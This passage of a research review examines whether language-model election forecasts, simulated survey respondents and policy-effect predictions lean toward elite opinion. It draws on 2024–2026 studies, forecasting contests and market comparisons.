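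Suppose a state voted for Trump over Harris by 52% to 48%, and a model predicts that 95% of each side's voters will stay with their party. The Republican then wins the simulated election by 51.8% to 48.2%. If only 90% of Trump's voters actually stay loyal but 97% of Harris's do, the Democrat wins by about the same margin. This modest difference in loyalty produces an error of about seven points in the margin, even though the model's text may have had no partisan lean. Differences in turnout could have a similar effect, since the people who vote in a midterm differ from those who vote for president.

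Verasight updated party identification to 2026, which should have captured some of the shift toward Democrats. The simulation's errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. If past votes had tied the forecast to 2024, the errors should have been largest among people who voted that year. The prediction depends more on the model when a persona has no firm party or past vote.

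Excessive caution could explain those errors. If GPT-6-sol gave people without a clear party nearly even odds of voting Democratic or Republican, it would have missed most of a Democratic surge among them. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 majority and all six races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. In a year like that, pulling every estimate toward a tie makes the forecast too Republican, while in a Republican year the same caution would make it too Democratic.

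An error in the Republicans' favor is also compatible with the expectation form of elite skew. The polls were 3.8 points too Republican, and informed people read polls, so a model that had absorbed their expectations in September 2026 would probably have underestimated the Democrats by a similar amount. Only the remaining 1.9 points would then need another explanation.

Finally, the total error could conceal a liberal lean. If the personas alone would have made the forecast nine points too Republican and the model's text moved it 3.3 points toward the Democrats, the result would be the observed 5.7-point error. Giving the same personas to an ordinary statistical model fitted to survey data would help separate these effects. If that model's forecast leaned just as far toward the Republicans, the personas would be the likely cause. Without that comparison, the Senate test can't establish whether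 the model has an elite skew, though it shows that any liberal lean was too weak to outweigh the other errors.

### A House forecast that leaned the other way

Another simulation of the same midterms had the opposite problem. In *Polling Without People* (*PS: Political Science & Politics*, 2026), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues simulated a single week of polling for the House of Representatives. They gave each persona a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The persona then reasoned in several stages, modelled on psychological research into how people answer surveys, before saying whether it would vote and for whom. The researchers used a regression to pool answers across similar groups, and poststratification to turn the results into national and district estimates.

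The simulation had Democrats winning the national House vote by 18.7 points, while the polling average at the time had them ahead by 8.7. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that the polls pointed to a Democratic wave but underestimated its size, so the simulation's error was probably smaller than the ten-point gap. But the 18.7-point margin would be right only if the House polls had missed by ten points, far more than the 3.8-point average error in Verasight's Senate races. Jonaitis and colleagues describe leftward bias as a persistent problem.

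They also ran a version with only demographic facts, which gave an estimate less favourable to Democrats. Adding biographies, memories and news moved the forecast toward the polls and then well past them. Personas that formed their judgments from news produced a larger Democratic margin than those that saw none, though the difference was very uncertain. If the difference is real, news coverage could be one way educated writers' views enter a forecast, even when the model's training text is balanced. The larger margin could also have reflected a real Democratic advantage that week.

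In the same election, Verasight's simulation was about two points more Republican than the Senate polls, while the Amsterdam simulation was ten points more Democratic than the House polls. Either result alone might have led someone to a confident conclusion about the politics of language models. The contrast suggests that how the personas are built can matter more than any lean in the model's text.

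### Why group differences come out too small or too large

Verasight also compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, a large survey of real voters. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. Smith's Pew report had found that simulations made group differences too large on survey questions. Yu and colleagues found the same for the 2020 election, in which men favoured Trump over Biden by two points but GPT-4o's simulated men favoured him by 47.6.

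The form of the answer is probably part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues had each simulated voter pick a party, while Verasight used probabilities, which understate differences between groups if the model is too cautious. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulated voters, a young black woman who worked in finance, had a 65% chance of voting for Harris. In exit polls, about nine in ten black women who voted chose Harris. Some of the other 35% covered staying at home or voting for a minor candidate, but probabilities this cautious will still understate the difference between black and white voters.

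Results also depend on what the personas include. When a persona doesn't specify a party, the model must infer one from details such as gender and occupation, and it tends to rely on stereotypes. Verasight's personas included party identification and 2024 vote, which left less variation for gender or age to explain.

The true size of the difference between groups may also matter. A model that assumes a moderate difference between any two groups will exaggerate small differences, like the two-point lead among men, and understate large ones, like those between black and white voters. Americans are more sharply divided in their votes than in their answers to many survey questions, so the same model could exaggerate differences in a general opinion survey and understate them in an election.

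A simulation that exaggerates differences between groups can also produce a total that looks skewed toward elite opinion. Suppose half of voters are graduates, and 40% of graduates and 56% of non-graduates vote Republican, giving the party 48%. A simulation that puts those shares at 20% and 66% gives the party 43%. This total is five points too low, even though the simulation makes non-graduates ten points more Republican than they are.

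## Models asked directly for political forecasts

Personas can distort a forecast, and the two midterm simulations leaned in opposite directions partly because of how researchers had built them. Asking a model directly for a percentage or probability avoids this complication, so any lean in the answer comes from the model itself, what it looked up or the wording of the question.

### Implied winners in the 2024 campaign

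In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models over 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They produced these by writing 573 questions and combining them with 22 variations, such as opening with "I am a Republican". Some of the models could search the web.

Many models refused to predict the winner, presumably because their developers had restricted what they could say about the election. Cen and colleagues therefore inferred a prediction from other answers. They had each model predict how voters would answer exit-poll questions, both for voters as a whole and for each candidate's voters separately. The electorate is a mixture of those groups, so the percentages imply how large each group is. With only Trump and Harris in the race:

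Trump's implied share = (all voters − Harris voters) / (Trump voters − Harris voters)

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Trump voters, 20% of Harris voters and 36% of all voters will call crime the most important factor in their vote. Trump's implied share is (36 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 40%, so the model has in effect predicted a Harris win.

These models implied a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others, whereas a consistent forecaster would imply the same vote share on every question. When GPT-4o predicted answers about policy issues, its electorate usually looked more like Harris voters, but it looked more like Trump voters on questions about the candidates, the workings of the federal government or life for the next generation. Sometimes no mixture of voters fitted its predictions. For example, the percentage of all voters it predicted would expect life to get better was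 lower than its percentages for Trump, Harris and Biden voters.

Trump won narrowly, so the correct share was about half on every question. GPT-4o therefore made the whole electorate too similar to Harris voters on policy, as a model with the preference form of elite skew would. But describing Trump voters as more extreme than they were would have produced the same result, and GPT-4o's answers on other subjects erred in the opposite direction.

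### Harris's popularity and Trump's

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata used the same records to check a simpler prediction. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would say "favorable", say "unfavorable" or not answer when an exit poll asked "Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favorable, or unfavorable?", and do the same for an identical question about Trump. The researchers used only prompts without a persona and compared each model's average prediction with five randomly chosen pre-election polls.

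| Poll | Dates in 2024 | People interviewed | Models' error on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 26–28 July | 1,025 adults | Too favourable |
| ABC News/Ipsos | 23–27 August | 2,496 adults | Too favourable, by about 10–15 points |
| Quinnipiac | 23–27 August | 1,611 likely voters | Too unfavourable, typically by 5–8 points |
| Gallup | 16–28 September | 1,023 adults | Too unfavourable, typically by 5–8 points |
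| CNN | 20–23 October | 1,704 registered voters | Too favourable |

All nine models that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability, counting some models twice because they were tested with and without web search. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted over 80%, when polls showed the public almost evenly split. Web search did not consistently help. The two most accurate models were Gemini 1.0 Pro with search and GPT-3.5-turbo, which was older and weaker than GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo.

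These figures are averages over several months, and single answers could be quite different. For example, on 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not overestimate Harris's favourability, predicting that 42% of voters would view her favourably and 51% unfavourably.

The errors on Trump were smaller and depended on the poll. ABC News and Quinnipiac interviewed people on the same five days, yet the models' predictions were well above one result and below the other. The two polls must have differed by more than ten points, perhaps because one covered all adults and the other only likely voters. When polls disagree that much, a five-point difference between a model and one of them is weak evidence that the model is wrong. The Harris error is more convincing because it went in the same direction against every poll. The models were also predicting the answers of people who had voted, while the polls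 covered broader groups weeks or months earlier, but this mismatch can't explain a prediction of 80% where the polls found an even split.

Parikh and colleagues say the pattern resembles a left-leaning error but give three reasons for caution. The models' task was to estimate what voters thought, not to express a preference. The much larger error on Harris suggests that the models lacked information about her, since a uniform ideological skew should have affected both candidates. And the results hold only relative to these polls.

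The second reason seems the strongest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) lists September 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training text, ten months before Harris became the nominee. Without search, GPT-4o had to estimate her popularity with no information about her campaign. The models' descriptions of the candidates don't support a simple preference for Harris either. When Cen and colleagues asked which candidate was most "likable", "competent" or "trustworthy", Harris and Trump scored about equally, although the models linked "compassionate" with Harris and "corrupt" with Trump.

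Still, ignorance alone should have led some of the nine models to underestimate, and it doesn't explain why search didn't help. Post-trained models also tend to describe people too kindly, which might matter most for a politician they know little about. Claude 3 Haiku answered the question about Trump but declined the one about Harris, so the nine models may not be typical even of their time.

### How good current systems are

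All of these models came out before July 2024, and today's are far better forecasters. ForecastBench, a contest run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, was the first named system to score above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event serves as its probability. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

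The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that comparing models against those predictions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, makes the same objection more forcefully in *Not So Fast*, comparing the contest to a race that the humans left two years ago.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville,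 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people.

Most of the leading entries are specialised systems, not chatbots that anyone can use. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

### Forecasts compared with market prices

A system that can see a market's price can easily match the market. ForecastBench's market questions include the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and superforecasters saw these prices too. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. Scores range from 0 to 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

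| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After Dominus corrected for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, and both passed a less strict test, though the superforecasters' score rests on only 57 questions. Some systems' forecasts were nearly always close to the price, but as Dominus points out, that doesn't prove they copied it, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market.

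Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater with and without such help. Several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent looks up whatever they disagree about. On ForecastBench, the system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. On a harder set of 322 betting questions about politics, economics and AI, it scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. (Lower is better.)

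These questions had already closed, so a search could turn up the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust claims that AI matches the best forecasters. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. When they set the forecast on every suspicious question to 50%, the ForecastBench score barely changed. They also ran the system on open bets, 64 of which closed within days. On those, it scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 bets are too few to show which forecasts better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than saying 50% every time.

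A mixture of one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price scored 0.106 on the harder questions, better than either alone. The system had not seen the prices and was blocked from the main betting sites, so it added something the market lacked. This is some evidence that these systems do more than repeat what informed people already think.

### Scores on political questions

Contest results usually combine politics with other topics, such as sport and finance, but Lu reports results by topic for 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024. More than 80 were political. One was whether Harris and Trump would debate, and another was whether either candidate's net favourability would pass a certain level. Each model received about 30 summaries of news articles. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 overall, while GPT-4o scored 0.169 and 0.188. Eleven of the 12 models did better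 on politics than on economics. Expert forecasters beat all of the models at the time.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, giving them only the question and no access to search. About half of the questions had closed after June 2025, later than most of the models' training text.

| Model | Brier score, all later questions | Brier score, politics |
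|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.205 |

Always giving the overall percentage of questions that ended in "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so even the Claude models showed only a little forecasting skill. Five of the six models did no worse on politics than on other subjects, though there were at most 64 political questions. The models answered from memory, so the test doesn't show how well they forecast with search. Li and colleagues also did not compare the forecasts with market prices.

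None of these scores shows which side the errors favoured, and the arithmetic of the Brier score makes a lean surprisingly cheap. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster adds a lean of b, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + b²

Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who gives the elite's preferred outcome ten points too much on every question loses only 0.1² = 0.01. The Bridgewater system trailed the market by more than that on the harder questions. A system with a ten-point lean could still tie with superforecasters if it were slightly better at everything else. Superforecasters could also have blind spots, which we couldn't detect from a tie.

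Alur and colleagues found that models also tend to hedge by pulling forecasts toward 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event that should get 85%. Statistical recalibration reduces this. Without it, hedging can look like an elite skew, as can estimates of public opinion that are too close to an even split.

### What slanted news does to a forecast

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) did measure direction in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*. They used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five were about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a certain town by a certain date, and the rest were about diplomacy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini predicted the market price up to seven days ahead.

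When the models saw only a description of the market and its recent prices, their predictions for Russian territorial gains averaged 2.0 points above the later price. Khandoga and colleagues then added English-language news, along with a price chart, a war map and traders' comments, and the gap rose to 3.4 points. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.4 points, and smallest for Flash, at 0.5. The two share training data, but Pro reasons at greater length, so longer reasoning apparently increased the slant's influence.

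Market prices also overstated the chance of Russian gains, by 3.5 points compared with what actually happened. Khandoga and colleagues describe the models as nearly matching the market's overestimate, but the models' 3.4-point figure is measured from the market price, not from actual outcomes. Compared with outcomes, the models overstated Russian success by nearly seven points.

When English-language material moved a prediction toward a Russian capture, the change was wrong 64–72% of the time. Comparing this with 50% is slightly unfair, because only three of the 65 territorial questions ended in "yes". Most prices therefore had to fall eventually, and almost anything that raised a prediction would have been wrong more than half the time. The result is more persuasive because the news misled a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, just as often, even though its training text covered the outcomes and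 its predictions without news had almost no bias.

Western media supplied 89% of the English articles, and none came from Ukrainian-language military analysts. The models' written reasoning included 77 references to Russia "advancing into" territory and 60 to what would follow "if Russia succeeds", but no equivalent references to Ukraine. When Khandoga and colleagues added reports from Ukrainian military bloggers and the General Staff, the bias fell for all three models, though it remained significant for two. Accuracy improved on average but not for every model, and predictions about diplomacy got worse. The Ukrainian sources are also obviously slanted, so part of the improvement may come from the two slants offsetting each other.

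Journalists and think-tank analysts expected Russian advances, and the models came to predict them too. If they count as an elite, this looks like the expectation form of elite skew. But nobody measured what the wider public expected, and ordinary readers of the same newspapers may have been equally wrong. The skew accounted for just 2–9% of the models' squared error, so a study that reported only accuracy would not have shown it.

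On another Ukraine question, all three models confidently predicted that President Zelenskyy would wear a suit to the pope's funeral. Statesmen generally do, but Zelenskyy had avoided suits since the invasion.

### Economic cause and effect

Forecasting a policy's effects requires some idea of what causes what, such as whether a higher minimum wage would reduce hiring. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on such questions using findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each model read a description of the setting and predicted whether one factor had increased another, decreased it, had no clear effect or had mixed effects.

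Lee and colleagues studied questions on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. Four language models identified 1,056 of these among 10,490 findings, and two economists who checked a sample agreed with nearly all the labels. The published result matched one side's expectation on 878 questions. The models averaged 70.3% accuracy when the result matched what supporters of intervention expected and 59.8% when it matched what supporters of markets expected.

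Seventeen of the 20 models had a gap in that direction. The gap was largest on healthcare, at 20 points, and only one point on trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on results that suited supporters of markets. Matching the questions for difficulty reduced the average gap only from 10.5 points to 9.5.

This accuracy gap exaggerates the models' lean. The published results favoured intervention on 57.7% of the 878 questions. Where a model's answer matched one of the two sides, it favoured intervention 59.5% of the time, less than two points more. Random guesses in those proportions would get 59.5% of the pro-intervention results right and 40.5% of the pro-market ones, a gap of 19 points. The models may have learned which kind of result economists publish more often. The direction of the wrong answers measures the lean more directly. In 15 models, more wrong answers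 favoured intervention than favoured markets, but on average the excess was only about two in every 100 errors for commercial models and seven for open ones.

Whether the remaining lean is an elite skew depends on which elite is meant. Academics and business owners might well disagree about the minimum wage, and Lee and colleagues did not ask either group, or the public, what they expected. The models may have read some of these journal articles in training, so the test may measure memory as well as judgment. Still, a user who asks how a new health subsidy will turn out has reason to know that most of these models more readily predicted the result an advocate of the subsidy would hope for.

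### Consensus at second hand

Search makes a model's forecasts much more accurate, but it also gives the model access to other people's forecasts. If pollsters interview too few of one party's supporters, the error can reach the model by several routes. Traders bet based on the polls, journalists write about the polls and the betting prices, and forecasters average the polls. A model that searches for news of the race then finds a poll, a price, a column and a forecast that all agree. It may treat them as four independent pieces of evidence, though all four depend on the same interviews, and so become more confident without becoming more accurate.

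Alur and colleagues' experiments on ForecastBench's market questions show how much work the price can do:

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model and search | 0.085 |
| Model, search and market price | 0.075 |

When given the price, the model without search was less accurate than the price itself. A user who saw only the improvement from 0.116 to 0.103 might credit the model with the traders' skill. A forecast that gives the price half of the weight also takes on half of the price's error. Blocking betting sites, as Alur and colleagues did, doesn't completely solve the problem, because news articles often quote the odds.

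Consulting several models protects against error less than one might expect. Li and colleagues found that even without search, models tended to miss the same questions, and the correlation between their squared errors rose from 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on newer ones. Events that surprise everyone explain part of this, but the rise was concentrated among the Claude models, which gave similarly hedged forecasts. Giving all the models the same articles would probably make their errors even more similar.

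As with the experts' Brexit forecasts, elite skew is the error a model adds by moving away from the polls toward what commentators expect. An error inherited from the polls is not elite skew in itself.

### The 2026 midterms

For the November 2026 midterms, models could have copied a consensus forecast that was right about the winner but wrong about the margin. The polls in Verasight's Senate test had leaned Republican, so a model that repeated them would also have leaned Republican, regardless of its own political bias.

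Betting markets did somewhat better late in the campaign. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that the markets had largely beaten late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (Laidlaw, 2026), published in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, also found that most of the markets' picks were right. But a *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign the markets were no more accurate than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets pulled ahead only as Election Day approached and the polls became stale.

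Since the polls had underestimated Democrats, a market that favored more of the winners probably had a smaller Republican lean. But counting winners doesn't measure that lean, because a market can give the winner a 55% chance when 90% would have been right. Markets also weren't reliable throughout the year. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on surprising results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

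*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) gives anecdotal evidence about chatbots asked directly for forecasts. Two weeks before the vote, David Wheeler, who writes a political newsletter, asked ten chatbots who would win the House and the Senate, and told them to consult the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model first. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. When he took the polls and markets away, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate, which Democrats won.

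The first set of answers was right, but the ten forecasts were hardly independent, because the chatbots were trained on much the same material. The second set does not fit the expectation of a liberal lean, since six of the ten wrongly favoured Republicans. Those six may have defaulted to the party in control, or relied on training text from before the Democratic surge. Wheeler also demanded one answer without hedging, so a chatbot that gave Republicans a 51% chance of keeping the Senate would have sounded as certain as one that gave them 90%.

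## Predicting how the public will react to policies, messages and events

Wheeler's chatbots could consult polls and betting markets before naming a winner. A government about to announce a tariff, or a campaign choosing between two slogans, often has no such data because nobody has asked the public yet. A model then has to predict the reaction from what it has learned about people in general. If it has learned a pundit's view of them, it has no recent poll to check that view against.

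Party identity also helps less in predicting reactions. If a persona is a Republican mother, her party is nearly enough to predict her vote, but not whether she wants schools to ban phones, let alone whether a leaflet would change her mind. A reaction is also a change in opinion, often of only a few points, so an error that is tolerable in an estimate of support can be larger than the reaction itself.

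Pollsters have good reason to want simulated respondents, because only roughly 0.5–2% of Americans will answer their calls and messages, according to Verasight. Gallup has begun researching digital twins. But Verasight's own test found much larger errors on newer questions than on Trump's approval rating. One of Morris and colleagues' GPT-5 simulations missed by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration. They don't say in their published summary whether the simulated public was too welcoming or too hostile, so the miss is not evidence for or against an elite skew.

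Pew's September 2026 study of digital twins has a separate chapter on "timely and topical" questions. Smith reports that simulations tend to make some answers look nearly universal, which would be especially misleading on such questions. If a simulation showed near-unanimous support for a new proposal, a campaign would have no earlier poll that revealed the opposition.

### Simulating a survey experiment

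Most research on predicted reactions uses survey experiments. Researchers divide people into groups at random, show one group a message and another group a neutral text or nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. The message's effect is a difference:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

To simulate the experiment, researchers have a model answer as the same kinds of people under each condition, then calculate the same difference. The prompt in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), for example, contains a person's background, their earlier questionnaire answers and the survey materials, followed by an instruction to complete the survey as that person would.

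The best-known test began as a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and used GPT-4 to simulate the responses. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

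The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, with Ashokkumar as lead author. Its archive has 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and it makes a slightly weaker claim about how GPT-4 compares with people, which is that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, commented at the time that GPT-4 had predicted many results surprisingly well, but that the findings came with a warning about what such predictions mean.

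The correlations remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training text ended, so memory doesn't explain this success. Most simulated elections have had weaker protection against contamination. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

### The right order and the wrong size

A high correlation and badly exaggerated effects can easily go together. Suppose a campaign tests three messages in favour of a climate policy that elites support:

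| Message | Real support | Simulated support | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | | |
| Lower bills | 41% | 53% | +1 | +3 |
| Cleaner air | 42% | 56% | +2 | +6 |
| New jobs | 43% | 59% | +3 | +9 |

The simulated effects correlate perfectly with the real ones, so a campaign that only needed to pick the best message would correctly choose the one about jobs. But it would expect 59% of the public to support the policy, when the true figure is 43%. Ten points of that 16-point error were present before anyone saw a message, and the other six come from exaggerating the message's effect.

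The ten points are an elite skew, and they cancel out when effects are calculated because each effect is the difference between two figures that are both ten points too high. A model can therefore predict experimental effects very well while greatly overstating support for what elites want. Hewitt and colleagues' correlation is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned something about persuasion, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 knew how popular a policy was to begin with.

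The reverse can also happen, as the title of *Statistical realism* suggests. If real support rises from 40% to 43% and simulated support rises from 41% to 49%, the simulated levels are within six points of the real ones, and the simulated answers may also vary realistically by age and class. But the simulation puts the effect at eight points when it is really three.

A model can exaggerate the effects of messages without having an elite skew. Suppose one message raises support for free trade by two points and another lowers it by two. A model that predicts a rise of six and a fall of six exaggerates both effects equally, so its error favours neither side. If it instead predicts a rise of six and a fall of one, it overestimates how easily the public can be persuaded of the view most economists hold. The general finding that GPT-4 overestimated effects doesn't distinguish between these cases.

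Pooling experiments on different subjects can also overstate how well a model would help a campaign choose a message. People change their minds more easily on some subjects than on others, and a model can score well by predicting those differences, but a campaign usually has to choose among messages on a single subject. Megastudies are closer to that situation because they test many interventions on the same outcome. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations for the model's predictions were lower than in the main archive, but still comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

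*Statistical realism* compared results for several kinds of participants using GPT, Gemini and Claude, each with two prompting methods. The difference between left- and right-wing participants was statistically significant in four of the six combinations, but it was positive in two of those and negative in the other two, both of which used Claude. If all three models had picked up the same political lean from similar text, the results should have been more consistent. The difference between people of high and low socioeconomic status had the same sign in all six combinations, although it was clearly significant in only three. This could reflect an elite skew. It could also mean that the models simulated one class less accurately but didn't give its members the opinions of the other.

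### From surveys to behaviour

People don't always do what they say in a survey, so some researchers have tried to predict the results of field experiments, which test interventions in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. The model may well have been trained on text about these experiments, so the figure could partly reflect memorization.

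The models had particular trouble with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Educated people often differ from the wider public on these subjects, so the failures could reflect elite blind spots. But an accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model overestimated or underestimated how much people would behave as elites would like.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dealt with the memory problem by using studies whose results first became public in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training text ended. The models read the researchers' preregistered plans and forecast the effects directly, without simulating people or having access to search. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. Two non-randomised papers examined school phone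 bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare results on different scales. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one SD is 50 percentage points. On the 862 questions from papers released since May, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 SD, equivalent to about 2.7 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. Its average error was nearly twice as large because a few papers were much harder to predict.

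Part of this error belongs to the trials. A trial with few participants gives an imprecise estimate of the true effect, so even a perfect forecast would often miss the reported result. Where the standard error (SE) was available, Vivalt therefore subtracted the expected contribution of this imprecision from each squared error:

adjusted squared error = (forecast − reported effect)² − SE²

If the forecast is 0.10, the reported effect 0.20 and the standard error 0.06, the squared error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0064. These are the averages for papers released since May:

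| Forecast | Squared error | Adjusted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

The adjusted figures cover fewer questions, but every model beat both simple rules in both columns. GPT-5.1 was clearly the weakest, while the newer models were close together. The models' uncertainty ranges contained the result about as often as they should have, and were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

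Vivalt's models exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. When Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the real difference averaged about 0.086 SD. For Fable 5, it averaged about 0.090 SD. This may be partly because the models are better, but they also forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants' responses, and economic trials differ from survey experiments.

These results are the strongest sign that current models can predict how people respond to something new. But they leave out much of what a government would want to know about public reaction, because economic trials mostly measure what people do and how they fare. A phone ban could raise test scores as a model predicted and still infuriate parents. Most of the 14,103 questions Vivalt originally generated dropped out because the papers didn't report a matching result, so the main sample covers effects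 that researchers planned to measure and then chose to publish.

Elite bias might make such forecasts too optimistic about the interventions. Researchers seldom test something they expect to fail, and a model could pick up their optimism from the registered plan. Slight exaggeration of effects is consistent with such optimism, but a model that exaggerated harmful effects just as much would get the same score on this measure. Vivalt's accuracy figures don't separate policies that elites favour from those they oppose.

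Other researchers have made the simulations more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. For studies outside the training set, this brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the real distributions of answers. Like the other overall scores, this figure doesn't measure whether any remaining error leaned toward elites' views.

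### Tying with the experts

GPT-4's forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the forecasts of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. In a second study, participants recruited through a university made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

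Vivalt compared the models with simple statistical rules and earlier research instead of human forecasters. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, smaller than the 0.093 SD from predicting each development trial with a weighted average of all the other trials of the same intervention and outcome. But the two errors come from different sets of trials, and an expert might have done better than an average.

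A model's tie with experts doesn't rule out elite blind spots, because experts are an elite. Pooling 119 forecasts doesn't cancel the mistakes that the experts share. If most psychologists overestimate how much a message about gender equality will change people's minds, a model that learned from their writing could tie with them by making the same mistake. Checking for shared bias would require the signed errors of both the model and the experts, preferably alongside forecasts from people without degrees.

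### Subjects on which elites and the public differ

Climate policy shows why the direction of a model's error is hard to guess. Most Americans underestimate public support for major climate policies, while Furnas found that elites in both parties overestimated the popularity of a carbon tax. A model could have learned either error from its training text. The overall scores reported by Hewitt, Chen, Vivalt and their colleagues combine many subjects, so they can't show which way a model would err on a carbon tax.

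On immigration, Morris and colleagues report a large error of 11.3 points in their simulation, but not its direction. In Weeber and colleagues' experiments, some models rated Syrians more warmly than Poles or Ukrainians, while the German participants did not. Those models overestimated openness toward Syrians, and German graduates may well be more open than other Germans. But the models weren't simulating anyone, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would predict the reaction to a new asylum law.

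Evidence on trade is weaker still. Lee and colleagues found that models were almost equally accurate on results that suited supporters of intervention and results that suited supporters of markets. But their questions were about the economic effects of trade policies, and voters may dislike a policy that economists think works or support a tariff even if it raises prices.

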